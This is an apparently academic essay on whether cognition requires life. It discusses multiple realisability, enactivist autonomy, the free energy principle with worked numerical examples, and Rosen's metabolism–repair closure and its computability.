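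Clark seems to have the stronger argument about machines. A camera on a motorised metal neck can move 10 cm and get the same 5.7° shift. Shapiro's example limits the shape and movements of a body, but gives no reason to think the body must be alive. Müller (2013), in *20 years after the embodied mind*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse. He thinks it is true that thought and body are intertwined in humans, and often true that engineers should exploit a robot's physical form, but probably false that cognition as such requires a body.

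Clark goes on to suggest that, for the purposes of cognitive science, a body is whatever allows a mind to sense, act and hand over work to its surroundings. Such a body could be scattered across several places and need not keep the mind alive. This view is hard to reconcile with the biological version of the enactive account, in which the system that maintains itself is also the one that makes sense of the world.

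Theorists of autopoiesis disagree about whether the parts of a living body can be far apart. Some enactivists count parts of the environment as parts of the living system. Mario Villalobos and Pablo Razeto-Barry object that the original theory did not intend this. They propose that living beings are autopoietic bodies, not merely autopoietic systems, and that the components of a body must be close together. Peeters (2019), in *Steering away from multiple realization*, replies with a thought experiment in which a brain is kept alive in an apparatus and connected wirelessly to the rest of its body somewhere else. If the two regulate each other closely enough, the whole would act and communicate like one of us, and Peeters thinks it would be alive.

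He does not claim that this settles the matter, and it probably doesn't. Villalobos and Razeto-Barry could reply that the brain and its life support form one compact living body, which operates a second body by remote control. The exchange is about where the parts of a living thing can be, not what they can be made of, so an artificial system with all its parts in one place would satisfy the requirement of proximity.

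### The embodied identity theory

Myin and Zahnoun (2018) challenge multiple realisability more directly in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*. They revive the kind of theory that Putnam attacked, but identify experience with an organism's interactions with its environment instead of with its brain states. Feeling that a sponge is soft, for example, is something a person does by squeezing it. If they stop squeezing, the feeling fades, and if they squeeze too hard, they feel the hardness of their own hand instead.

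Myin and Zahnoun do not see Putnam's octopus as a problem for the identity theory. They take the theory to be about how an experience relates to an outside description of that same experience, whereas Putnam compared two outside descriptions, one mental and one physical. Their reading protects the claim that each experience is identical with some interaction, but it leaves open whether a differently built creature could have an experience of the same kind, which was Putnam's question. They treat that as an empirical question about whether two cases are similar enough for a given purpose. For example, a doctor might group several painkillers together but separate them for a patient with an allergy.

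Myin and Zahnoun argue that cognition seems to be multiply realisable almost automatically, as chess is, if it is information processing, but that this does not follow if it is a coordination of organism and environment on many scales at once. They suggest that only certain kinds of system may be able to have so many levels of activity that sustain one another, though they leave the argument for later work. A mathematical model of such a system would show only that it can be simulated. This possibility is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the governor, which is simple enough to describe in two lines of equations.

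### A test for multiple realisation

If cases are to decide the question, one needs a standard for what counts as a case. Polger and Shapiro proposed one in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things realise the same kind in different ways if they meet four conditions:

- One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
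- The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Roughly, two things count as different realisations only if they do the same thing by relevantly different means. Red and blue corkscrews don't qualify, because colour does not help to remove corks. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design don't qualify either, because both metals contribute the same property, rigidity.

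Wheeler uses a biological example to argue against Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who think that a process as distinctive as cognition should depend on equally distinctive lower-level processes, and that in practice these are neural. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have alcohol dehydrogenases, enzymes that turn alcohol into acetaldehyde. The vertebrate and fly enzymes evolved independently. Their sequences show no similarity, they fold into different shapes, and they use different chemical reactions.

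Physiologists can group the two enzymes together by what they do, while biochemists put them in different families. The enzymes also differ in the parts that carry out the reaction: the vertebrate enzyme uses a zinc atom to hold the alcohol in position, while the fly enzyme contains no metal and relies on its amino acids. This goes beyond ordinary variation, such as that between versions of the human enzyme that carry out the same chemistry at different speeds, so the case passes the test.

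Wheeler is therefore right that a distinctive function can have more than one kind of realiser. But both enzymes are proteins made by living cells, so they are not evidence for substrate independence. Conversely, a change of material is not always multiple realisation. A silicon neuron that worked in the same way as a real one in every relevant respect might, like the aluminium corkscrew, not be a case of it. Polger and Shapiro could be right to doubt that multiple realisation is common even if minds do not need living tissue.

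### The problem of grain

The result of the test depends on how finely one describes the function. Chemical plants can make acetaldehyde by passing alcohol vapour over copper at well over 200 °C. Copper therefore performs the enzymes' function if that function is turning alcohol into acetaldehyde, but not if it is doing so in water at body temperature and passing the hydrogen to a molecule that the cell will use elsewhere. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither is obviously the right one.

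Robert Rupert relies on a fine-grained description of memory to argue that notebooks are not part of it. People remember pairs of words better if they have thought up their own connection between the words. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and a notebook in which someone else has written the connections will not produce it. Wheeler imagines a person who stores and retrieves information perfectly well but does not show the effect. Psychologists would be very interested in this person, but Wheeler doubts that any would say the person had no memory. If he is right, the ordinary scientific notion of memory is already fairly coarse-grained.

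But a coarse notion can count too many things as cognitive. Mark Sprevak imagines a Martian whose brain contains a program for calculating dates in the Mayan calendar, which the Martian never uses. If the program is part of the Martian's mind, then by the parity principle the same unused program on a person's desktop computer is part of that person's mind. Few people would accept this. Wheeler replies that being inside a head does not make something cognitive, so the Martian's program may not be part of its mind either. This reply blocks the argument, but as he acknowledges, it requires an account of what makes a process cognitive wherever it happens. A functionalist who wants to include machines needs the same account.

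Wheeler thinks that some descriptions are too coarse. Artificial neural networks can apply what they have learned to new cases and keep working after minor damage, partly because of the mathematical relations among many small units. A description in terms of beliefs and concepts would leave out these relations. But engineers can build such networks in different materials, so an account can be quite fine-grained without favouring living tissue.

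### Fine-grained functionalism and "MR 2.0"

Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the important details may be at a much smaller scale, in the activity of molecules inside cells, a view Harrison and colleagues discuss as fine-grained functionalism. He accepts that a robot can learn and perceive in a coarse sense, but an organism that learns has an entirely different make-up at smaller scales. Water molecules strike each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times per second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. The cell's information processing is also closely connected to its metabolism. Godfrey-Smith thinks some of these features matter to cognition in their own right, and not just as ways of realising a cognitive system.

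One of his examples is that a neuron's own activity changes how it will respond in future. This is plausibly important, but not unique to cells. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, and Rouleau and Levin mention memristors as something that both living and artificial systems can have. The connection with metabolism is harder to reproduce, but cognition less obviously depends on it. Harrison and colleagues concede that exactly how the mind depends on such processes is still an open question.

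The philosophers Brunet and Halina have objected that engineers could build molecular computers that use random motion as cells do. Harrison and colleagues reply that the designers would still treat the molecules as hardware for running a separate cognitive program. Fine-grained functionalists care whether the small-scale motion is part of the cognitive process, and in such a computer it would be present only in the hardware.

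Godfrey-Smith takes his view to be incompatible with multiple realisability. Chirimuuta thinks the idea can be repaired, and calls the traditional version "MR 1.0" and her replacement "MR 2.0". Biologists often assume that different structures could perform the same function, because this helps them decide which physical details they can ignore in an experiment. They can assume this without also assuming that living material is unimportant. On her view, the functions of nervous systems can be multiply realised even if nervous systems depend on living, metabolising cells to function.

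Harrison and colleagues adopt MR 2.0 and use it to say what Putnam's phrase "suitably organised" might require. They draw on the physics of active matter, which is made of units that themselves convert energy into motion, such as the molecular motors in a living cell or some self-propelled oil droplets. A thin layer of heated oil can also form a regular pattern of circulating currents, but its molecules are passive and the pattern lasts only as long as heat is supplied at the boundary. Harrison and colleagues suggest that cognition needs material that can organise itself through the activity of its own units.

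MR 2.0 is easier to defend than Putnam's version, partly because it is a weaker claim. It is compatible both with the view that cognition requires living cells and with the view that any suitable active material is enough, so it does not settle whether a non-living machine could have cognition. To choose between the two views, someone would have to show what active parts contribute to learning or deciding that passive parts controlled by a program could not.

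### Replacing brain, body and world

A well-known thought experiment seems to avoid the problem of grain. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to believe that their mind disappears at any particular replacement. Chalmers used an argument of this kind to defend the view that consciousness depends on functional organisation.

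Schilling and Krauss extend the idea of step-by-step replacement to the whole loop of brain, body and environment that embodied theories emphasise. They argue that artificial hardware could replace the neurons, then a robotic or virtual body could replace the biological one, and a virtual world the physical one. Eventually, even the brain might be simulated. Consciousness should survive every step if it depends on how the loop is organised.

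Schilling and Krauss predict from this that, as equivalent artificial parts replace biological ones, measurable signs of consciousness, such as the integration of brain activity and the stability of a system's model of itself, should not change abruptly unless a critical part of the loop fails. Nobody has replaced a whole brain this way, but they point out that sensory implants and motor prostheses already work with the nervous system with no indication of disrupting experience. This is fairly weak support. A cochlear implant uses at most about two dozen electrodes to do the work of some 3,500 sensory cells in the ear, and many users who understand speech well have trouble hearing music properly. The implant is a useful but imperfect substitute for one of the brain's inputs, and it leaves the brain itself in place.

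The prediction would also be hard to refute, because one could blame any abrupt change on the failure of a critical part. A smooth transition would not show that nothing had been lost, either. If a gardener replaces the plants in a hedge one by one with convincing plastic copies, the hedge never changes suddenly and still hides the neighbours just as well, but by the end it has stopped growing. Artificial neurons might similarly preserve all of a brain's signals while its metabolism gradually disappeared.

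The phrase "exactly the same job" therefore raises the problem of grain again. Besides passing on electrical signals at the right time, a neuron responds to hormones, influences the local blood supply, and grows and loses connections. An artificial part that did all of this would be close to a living cell, while a simpler part would preserve only the functions its designers had chosen. The simpler part may be enough for abilities such as remembering a list, which researchers assess by performance, so the argument is stronger for many kinds of cognition than for consciousness. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that self-maintenance is part of cognition.

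The halfway stage, in which a biological brain has a virtual body and a virtual world, is the most instructive. Schilling and Krauss admit that this case concerns the inputs to a brain that is already conscious, and does not by itself show that a simulation could be conscious. The brain might feel hungry and look for virtual food, but somebody outside would still have to supply it with real glucose. In an animal, the loop of perceiving and acting is connected to the processes that keep it alive, because what the animal does affects whether it eats. In the vat that connection is broken, and if a computer then replaces the brain, somebody outside has to supply the electricity that keeps the system running.

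## Does cognition require a system that produces and maintains itself?

A functionalist can say that where a brain or computer gets its energy has nothing to do with whether it has a mind. Biological enactivists think the source matters a great deal, because they believe only a system that has to keep itself going can have purposes of its own.

### Life–mind continuity

Their position is one of several that philosophers call life–mind continuity. Peter Godfrey-Smith gave the standard formulations in 1994. Weak continuity is the claim that everything with a mind is alive, though some living things may not have minds. Strong continuity is the claim that life and mind share an abstract pattern of organisation, and that the functional properties typical of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. For example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar and a person planning a week's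 shopping both regulate their energy supply, but the person does so in a much richer way.

The names are misleading when applied to machines, because weak continuity rules out a mind in something that isn't alive, while strong continuity alone does not, as Oest points out in *Life–Mind Continuity*. If the properties that life and mind share are enough to make something alive, anything with a mind is alive. But if they are only part of what life requires, a machine might have all of them, and a mind, without being alive. Godfrey-Smith wrote that anything that thinks must have "a lot of what it takes to be alive", and Oest replies that having a lot of what it takes is not the same as having all of it. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he had meant a version of strong continuity that implies weak continuity. Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston defend a version that does not imply it.

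| Thesis | Could something that is not alive have a mind? | Does every living thing have a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak continuity | No | Not necessarily |
| Strong continuity, if the shared properties are only part of what life requires | Possibly | Not necessarily |
| "Where there is life there is mind" (Matthew Sims's entailment thesis) | Possibly | Yes |
| Life and cognition are the same thing (Maturana and Varela) | No | Yes |

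Even a "no" in the middle column does not rule out non-biological hardware, since a self-maintaining system without cells might still count as alive.

In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) objects to identifying the realm of cognition with that of biology. He thinks a good theory should distinguish the subject matter of cognitive science from that of other sciences and leave room for artificial intelligence. The demand to leave room for AI is not a strong reason on its own, since the theory is supposed to help decide whether a machine could have cognition. The other demand is more reasonable, because if every bacterium has cognition simply by being alive, the word "cognition" covers nothing that biologists didn't already study.

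Some enactivists avoid this result. Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo hold that cognition requires a nervous system as well as sense-making, whereas Evan Thompson, at least in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*, treats sense-making as cognition and finds it in all living things. Fred Keijzer, more cautiously, uses the ways organisms maintain their metabolism to mark out a field of research, and expects scientists to revise the concept of cognition as they learn more. This gives researchers a reason to study bacteria, but doesn't show that a machine must lack whatever they find there.

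### From a feedback loop to a purpose

Froese and Ziemke argue most explicitly that self-maintenance is necessary for cognition. They start with the philosopher Hans Jonas's example of a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo senses a ship, steers towards it, senses the result and steers again, so it has a closed loop of sensing and moving. But the goal of sinking the ship belongs to the people who launched the torpedo.

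Engineers sometimes try to give a robot goals by adding a "value system", a signal that changes its behaviour according to how well it is doing. Domenico Parisi, for example, described a robot with two extra inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that such inputs affect what the robot does, but they think the robot "wants" to drink only in a metaphorical sense, because an outside observer supplies the meaning of the inputs.

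A functionalist would reply that the robot's "hunger" input should be judged by its causes and effects rather than by its name, just as a rat's hunger doesn't depend on what neuroscientists call the neurons involved. The argument therefore needs some further difference between the rat and the robot.

Jonas argued that a machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going to exist. A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, whereas a mouse whose metabolism has stopped is dead. Jonas concluded that an organism has at least one concern of its own, which is to continue existing. Froese and Ziemke turn this into their first requirement, that constitutive autonomy is necessary for intrinsic purpose, meaning a purpose that belongs to the system itself and not to its designer or user.

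The contrast is not quite as sharp as Jonas makes it. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that they had revived tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, from Antarctic moss that had been frozen for thirty years. The tardigrades' metabolism had stopped or nearly stopped, yet it seems natural to say that the same animals woke up. An enactivist can reply that a frozen tardigrade has no purposes until it thaws, and that its structure came from earlier metabolic activity. That seems fair, but it puts less emphasis on whether a system must run continuously and more on whether it built itself and needs to do so again.

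Froese and Ziemke conclude that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and Di Paolo's adaptivity. They add adaptivity, which allows a system to treat some conditions as better or worse than others, because constitutive autonomy is all or nothing.

They do not claim that the two together are enough for agency, and they expect to add requirements as enactive theorists deal with emotion and social life. They also admit that a meaningful perspective does not follow logically from a precarious existence, and they ask readers to judge that step by how coherent the resulting theory is.

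The theory does explain some cases well. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2018) describes a patient with a life-threatening illness who takes a poisonous drug in slowly increasing doses. The patient's body adapts until it depends on an amount that would harm most people. The drug's molecules have not changed, but they are now good for this patient because of how the patient's body keeps itself going.

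But organisms differ from torpedoes in more than self-maintenance. They also have a long evolutionary history, most grow, and many learn. Ruth Millikan, for instance, explains biological purposes by what past generations were selected for, and her account does not require that an organism currently produce itself. Froese and Ziemke give a plausible account of why self-maintenance would matter, but comparing today's animals with today's machines cannot show which differences are essential.

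### Does autonomy need molecules?

Varela complained in the late 1970s that people who applied autopoiesis to things like social institutions were confusing it with autonomy. He applied his own, more general notion of closure to the nervous system, the immune system and whole animals. Since that notion does not require molecules, Froese and Ziemke's first requirement is about organisation, not chemistry. They add, however, that agency may also have material and energetic requirements that are just as important.

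Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, think cognition does require a system that produces and maintains itself, but that Maturana and Varela's definition of such a system is too abstract because it leaves out energy. They distinguish structures that last by themselves, such as rocks, from those that last only while matter and energy flow through them, such as whirlpools and hurricanes. In a whirlpool, the overall pattern keeps the water moving in a way that preserves the pattern. A whirlpool is too simple to do much about its surroundings, but a cell makes a membrane and uses it to control some of the conditions it needs.

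Barandiaran and Moreno use the pumps in a cell's membrane to explain how norms could arise. The pumps keep certain chemicals inside the cell at the concentrations its reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane and its pumps. They call a process functional if it contributes to the system's self-maintenance, and normative if other processes in the system depend on that contribution. A pump that stops working has therefore gone wrong by a standard that comes from the cell itself.

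On this account, an autonomous system needs its environment from the beginning, because it consists of a flow of matter and energy that it cannot supply alone. The system need not be based on carbon chemistry, but something physical must depend on its processes continuing to sustain one another, so a diagram of processes pointing to one another in a circle is not enough.

### The robot on the table

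Paul Bourgine and John Stewart directly challenged this view in 2004. Stewart had earlier argued that life and cognition are the same, but he and Bourgine now treated them as distinct. According to Froese and Ziemke, Bourgine and Stewart defined a system as cognitive if and only if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint". Bourgine and Stewart deliberately left this term vague so that it could also apply to non-living systems.

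Their example is a robot whose constraint is to keep moving around a table without falling off. It produces none of its own parts, so if it counts as cognitive, autopoiesis is not necessary for cognition. They also give a mathematical model of a chemical system that they consider autopoietic but too simple to have sensations or actions, which would mean that autopoiesis isn't sufficient either.

Froese and Ziemke largely agree that autopoiesis is not sufficient, since they add adaptivity for a similar reason. They reject the claim about the robot because its constraint comes from outside. If the experimenters add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table, then by the definition it stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. They also object that Bourgine and Stewart define an action too broadly, as any interaction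 that affects the nearby environment or changes the system's relation to it. A gust of wind that pushes the robot along changes its relation to the table, but the robot has not done anything. Di Paolo avoids this problem by counting something as behaviour only if the system regulates its interaction with its surroundings instead of merely undergoing it.

The example of the left half of the table refutes the definition as it stands. Nobody, enactivist or not, should accept that an experimenter can switch a robot's cognition on and off by changing a rule in a notebook.

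The standard need not come from self-production, however. Falling off the table differs from crossing the middle because a fall may smash the robot and stop it navigating. Bourgine and Stewart could restrict viability constraints to conditions the system must meet to keep working. The robot could then break its own constraint only by doing something that damages it. They could also meet the objection about action by building a robot that detects how quickly it is approaching the edge and slows down in time. This robot would still not produce any of its parts.

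Froese and Ziemke would presumably reply that the damage matters to the robot's owner but not to the robot, which has no identity of its own to lose. This reply begs the question because it assumes that only a self-produced identity can supply a standard, which Bourgine and Stewart deny. Froese and Ziemke do give an independent reason for the assumption, Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines, but it makes the assumption plausible without proving it.

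The disagreement is also partly about words. Bourgine and Stewart define cognition by what a system does with its sensations, while Froese and Ziemke want to explain how anything can matter to a system. A system can navigate without caring where it ends up, so there is little reason to require self-production in a theory of navigation, but more in a theory of caring.

Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi take an intermediate position close to Di Paolo's. They accept much of Bourgine and Stewart's definition but hold that minimal cognition requires both a self-produced identity and an active exchange with the environment.

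### Habits that sustain themselves

Suppose doctors made a person's body indestructible, so that it no longer needed food and could not decay. On a strict reading of Jonas, this person would have lost the source of all concern. But it is hard to believe they would immediately stop caring about their children or their half-finished novel. An enactivist could say that these concerns are left over from when the person's body was precarious. A more interesting reply is that a person has more than one identity to maintain, and could still lose some of them in an indestructible body.

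Di Paolo suggested applying the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. In sensorimotor autonomy, habits and patterns of action, rather than chemical reactions, sustain one another. For example, cycling to work keeps a woman fit, being fit makes cycling pleasant, and because she cycles she has never learned the bus timetable. If she stops for a winter, she loses some fitness and gets used to the bus, and the habit may not come back. The pattern therefore depends on her continuing to cycle.

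This approach also has a practical attraction. If a robot must produce its own identity, engineers cannot simply build the finished agent. Froese and Ziemke think engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) note in *The Problem of Meaning* that this has proved difficult. Researchers have instead used models of habit formation to try to build robots whose patterns of sensing and moving become self-sustaining. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that such patterns can ground an agent's values and goals much as biological autonomy does in living things.

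Sensorimotor autonomy fits human life better than metabolism alone, because cognitive norms often differ from the norms of survival. A smoker's habit might include a coffee break, a cigarette and the company of other smokers. A day without nicotine threatens this pattern, even though it is good for the smoker's lungs. People also go on hunger strike for political causes, and a chess player can make a terrible move without endangering their health. If such norms can be independent of metabolism in organisms, it is less obvious that a machine would need a metabolism to have them.

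But norms that are independent of metabolic norms may still require a metabolism. The smoker's habit can conflict with the body's needs, but it still depends on a living body. Oest describes a version of continuity, developed by Di Paolo and colleagues, in which the organic, sensorimotor and social sides of human cognition are partly independent but affect one another throughout. This allows for sensorimotor norms that don't reduce to survival, without implying that they could exist in a robot.

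A durable body does not in itself rule out sensorimotor autonomy, because the definitions of closure and precariousness refer to processes. A robot could have steel legs that last for decades and habits that fade within a week unless it practises them. For the robot to have sensorimotor autonomy, those habits would have to sustain one another and be liable to disappear without that support.

A computer's ordinary working memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit typically has to refresh it every 64 milliseconds. The contents of the memory are therefore physically precarious, but they are not normally part of a closed network, because the circuit refreshes them regardless of what they are. A robot's habits would meet the definition only if the robot's behaviour affected whether those habits survived.

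Meeting the definition may still not be enough. A river's current keeps its channel clear of silt, and the channel keeps the current concentrated. If either failed, the other would too, but nobody thinks a river has goals. An enactivist can answer that the river lacks adaptivity, since it does not detect that its channel is silting up and act to prevent it. This is a good answer, and it means that a robot with self-sustaining habits would also have to regulate its behaviour to protect them.

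The robot would still differ from an animal in what it had to lose. An animal that loses its habits of finding food will die, but a steel robot that lost its habits could acquire others or have the old ones restored from a backup. Those who think concern must ultimately be about staying alive will consider the robot's autonomy a mere imitation. Those who think a way of life can be at risk separately from a body have no obvious reason to exclude the robot, and the case of the indestructible person gives their view some support.

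*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a similar range of verdicts on AI systems that regulate internal variables roughly as an animal regulates its body. A strict autopoietic theorist can regard such a system as an engineering analogue without biological autonomy, a moderate can regard it as a step towards synthetic autonomy, and a functionalist can regard it as a specification of the mechanism of autonomy. All three could still agree on everything the system does.

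Some researchers relax the requirement further. *OpenLife* (2026) defines lifelike autonomy as acting in a way that contributes to one's own continued existence. This keeps the link between action and survival but does not require an agent to produce its own parts, so a robot that finds its own charging point would partly meet it. This definition makes artificial autonomy much easier to achieve, but it drops self-production, which was supposed to explain why continued existence would matter to the agent.

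### The free energy principle

It would help to have a mathematical criterion that captured what organisms do without mentioning what they are made of. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is the best-known candidate. According to the principle, organisms keep themselves in the states that are typical of their kind by minimising a quantity called free energy. This is a measure of information and not the free energy of chemistry. One way of writing it is:

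F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)] − ln p(s)

Here s is what the system senses and x is the state of its surroundings, which it cannot observe directly. The probabilities p come from a model of how s and x are related, and q is the system's current estimate of x. D measures how far q is from the correct estimate given the model and s, and is zero if they match. The last term, −ln p(s), which researchers call surprise, is large when s is improbable.

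Imagine a small aquatic creature whose model puts the probability of being in warm water at 90% and in cold water at 10%. Its sensor is right 90% of the time in both. The creature's estimate starts at 90% warm, and then the sensor reads "cold". Under the model, this reading has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the surprise is 1.71. Given the reading, warm and cold water are equally likely, and the creature's old estimate diverges from these probabilities by D = 0.37. Its free energy is the sum of the surprise and D, which is 2.08.

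The creature can reduce its free energy to 1.71 by changing its estimate to 50%. To reduce it further, it must change what it senses. If it swims until the sensor reads "warm", a reading with a probability of 0.82, and updates its estimate again, its free energy falls to 0.20. Active inference means choosing actions to reduce free energy over time. Since the "expected" states are supposed to be the ones in which this kind of creature survives, reducing free energy looks like a mathematical version of staying alive.

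However, the same mathematics fits many things that no one regards as agents. One example is Watt's governor, which Baltieri and colleagues redescribed in this way. Another is two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Small vibrations in the beam gradually synchronise the pendulums, after which the position of one is a good guide to the position of the other. One can then describe each pendulum as inferring what the other is doing.

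Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. It is only a way of describing the clocks, and neither pendulum can actively change its relation to the other. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects its actions according to the free energy it expects them to lead to. Roughly, a good action will probably bring about the sensations the model favours or give the system useful information about its surroundings. The aquatic creature might compare swimming left with swimming right before it moves. Tschantz and colleagues simulated a bacterium that learned chemotaxis in this way.

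The distinction excludes pendulums, but it corresponds more closely to adaptivity than to constitutive autonomy. An engineer could give the robot on the table a model in which it is nearly always on the table, and have it choose the movements with the lowest expected free energy. The robot would regulate its behaviour fairly well, but the engineer would have decided which states were probable under the model. The dispute about where the viability constraint comes from would then become a dispute about where the model's probabilities come from. Kiverstein and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they say that the free energy principle cannot solve the problem of meaning without enactive theory. They want to use the principle to model autonomy, which is a more modest role than serving as a criterion for it.

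Two groups of critics doubt that it can play even this role. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues focus on what enactivists call interactional asymmetry. A bacterium and the water around it affect each other, but only the bacterium adjusts the interaction to suit its needs. According to Kiverstein and colleagues' summary, Aguilera and colleagues show that the principle's mathematical assumptions apply only to systems that interact symmetrically with their environment. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, the principle may suit bacteria less well than it suits a pair of identical clocks on a beam, which do interact symmetrically.

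Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the principle's great generality is an advantage because it can approximately represent many systems, perhaps including those with sensorimotor autonomy. An approximate model can be useful to an engineer, but this reply is a rather weak answer to the objection. The asymmetry is part of what is supposed to distinguish an agent from its surroundings, so an approximation without it would omit what it was meant to model.

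Di Paolo and colleagues object that the principle cannot capture an organism's history. The mathematics describes a system that tends to return to a steady pattern of states and, once it has returned, keeps no trace of how it got there. But living things go through changes after which the old pattern no longer applies, such as embryonic development, metamorphosis and symbiosis. A caterpillar that always returned to the states typical of caterpillars would never become a butterfly. People change in this way too, though less dramatically, when they learn a skill or start to use a new tool.

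Kiverstein and colleagues answer that systems engaged in adaptive active inference will tend to be metastable, which means that they repeatedly approach stable patterns without settling into any of them. Kelso's work on finger movements provides a simple illustration. If two fingers have different natural speeds, the equation for their relative phase gains an extra term for the difference. With that term set at 1.05, a at 1 and b at 0, it becomes:

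dφ/dt = 1.05 − sin φ

The right-hand side never reaches zero, so the fingers have no attractor and never stay in a fixed relation. But the phase changes at a rate of only 0.05 at 90°, compared with 2.05 at 270°. The fingers therefore seem to coordinate for a while, drift apart and then come together again.

This shows how a system can avoid settling down, but these fingers do not learn anything. They repeat the same cycle, and the next movement depends only on the current phase. To answer Di Paolo and colleagues, a model would also need parameters that change with the system's history and, in the case of metamorphosis, perhaps entirely new variables. Kiverstein and colleagues think that adaptive active inference can be extended to metastable systems that learn from their history, but they acknowledge that they know of no one who has built such a model.

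## Can the organisation of a living system be computed?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no computer program can model a living organism, because of the way the organism's parts produce one another. If he was right, a digital computer could not even reproduce what organisms do. Showing that he was wrong would not settle whether a simulated organism would be alive or have cognition.

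"Computable" here means that a Turing machine could work out the result by following a finite list of rules. Mathematicians have proposed several other definitions of rule-following, and all the general ones turned out to be equivalent. This equivalence is the main evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following definite rules. The thesis leaves open whether everything in nature follows such rules.

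### Rosen's metabolism–repair systems

Rosen developed his model from the late 1950s and gave the fullest statement of it in *Life Itself* (1991). He borrowed two of Aristotle's causes. In the equation b = f(a), the material cause of b is a, the thing that gets transformed, and the efficient cause is f, which does the transforming. When a cell breaks down sugar, the sugar is a material cause and the enzymes are efficient causes. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, present the model as three maps:

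- Metabolism: f(A) = B
- Repair: Φ(B) = f
- Replication: B(f) = Φ

A is the food and energy that the cell takes in, f is roughly its enzymes, and B is everything they produce. Enzymes break down, so the cell needs a process Φ that makes new ones out of B. (Rosen called this repair, although "replacement" would be more accurate.) Φ wears out too. Another map could produce it, but that map would need a further one, and so on. Rosen avoided this regress by letting B, which the cell already makes, produce Φ.

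The product B can also act as a map from enzymes to repair processes. Suppose a cell could have either of two sets of enzymes, f₁ or f₂, and either of two repair processes, Φ₁, which turns B into f₁, or Φ₂, which turns B into f₂. If we know B, we can tell from the enzymes which repair process made them. B therefore pairs each set of enzymes with one repair process, which is all that a map from f to Φ has to do. This would not work if two repair processes turned B into the same enzymes, so the model requires a fairly special kind of cell.

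Rosen called the result closure to efficient causation. The system produces everything that carries out its transformations, although its food still comes from outside. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) expresses this in chemical terms as the requirement that an organism generate the catalysts it needs, and treats this much as uncontroversial. Rosen's closure resembles the enactivists' operational closure, but concerns only what carries out the transformations.

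An imaginary chemical system that biochemists in this field often use shows how few reactions closure requires. Its foods are S, T and U, and each product is named after its ingredients.

| Reaction | Catalyst | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU | Metabolism |
| ST + U → STU | SU | Repair |
| S + U → SU | STU | Replication |

Both catalysts slowly decay. If the SU runs out, the remaining STU makes more. If the STU runs out while there is still some ST and SU, they can replace it. But if both catalysts run out, no amount of food will start the system again. The regress stops because STU does two jobs. (In Rosen's equations the product of metabolism does the extra job, whereas here the catalyst of metabolism does it.)

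### Rosen's proof and its critics

Rosen claimed that no machine could be closed in this way. In Mossio and colleagues' reconstruction of his proof, if a Turing machine can compute a model of a system, one can split the system into elements so that anything with two roles appears as two physically separate things. STU, for example, would have to be split into one thing that makes ST and another that makes SU. Each of these would need its own maker, each maker would have two roles, and the regress would return. No computation that halts could achieve this closure, so Rosen concluded that organisms are not machines.

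Rosen's defenders do not all draw the same conclusion. A. H. Louie, a former student of his, argues that a living system must have some non-computable models but may also have computable ones. Louie and Kercel (2007) add that imitations of such systems are uninformative about their key properties. Letelier and colleagues argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a subset of Rosen's systems and therefore not computable either. If so, the simulations of autopoiesis that researchers have run since the 1970s did not reproduce it.

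Chu and Ho's *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006) concluded that some of Rosen's central notions are ill defined and that his proof is wrong. One of the assumptions they identify in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007) is that, for machines, analytic modelling is the inverse of synthetic modelling. Roughly, taking a description of the machine apart should give the same pieces one would use to assemble it.

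This is doubtful even for simple machines. One can describe two identical pendulums on a shared beam by the average of their angles and the difference between them. For small swings, the average and the difference oscillate independently, each at its own frequency. They are separate parts of the description, but neither is a physical part that could be removed from the machine.

Louie rejected Chu and Ho's criticism as wrong and irrelevant. Even if they are right, they have only removed a reason to believe that closure is uncomputable. Someone has to produce a computable example of closure to refute the claim itself.

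### Closure as a computer program

Mossio and colleagues do this with the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Writing fA means applying f to A. The same expression can be a function in one place, an input in another and a result in a third, as Rosen's B has to be. His equations become:

fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ

Replacing Φ and then B in the middle equation gives:

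f = ((fA)f)(fA)

This defines f in terms of itself, which is common in programming. The lambda calculus has an expression Y such that YG = G(YG) for any function G. If G turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG satisfies the equation, and B and Φ follow from f. Researchers sometimes reduce Rosen's circle to the smallest possible case, f = f(f), which the same method solves if G turns x into x(x).

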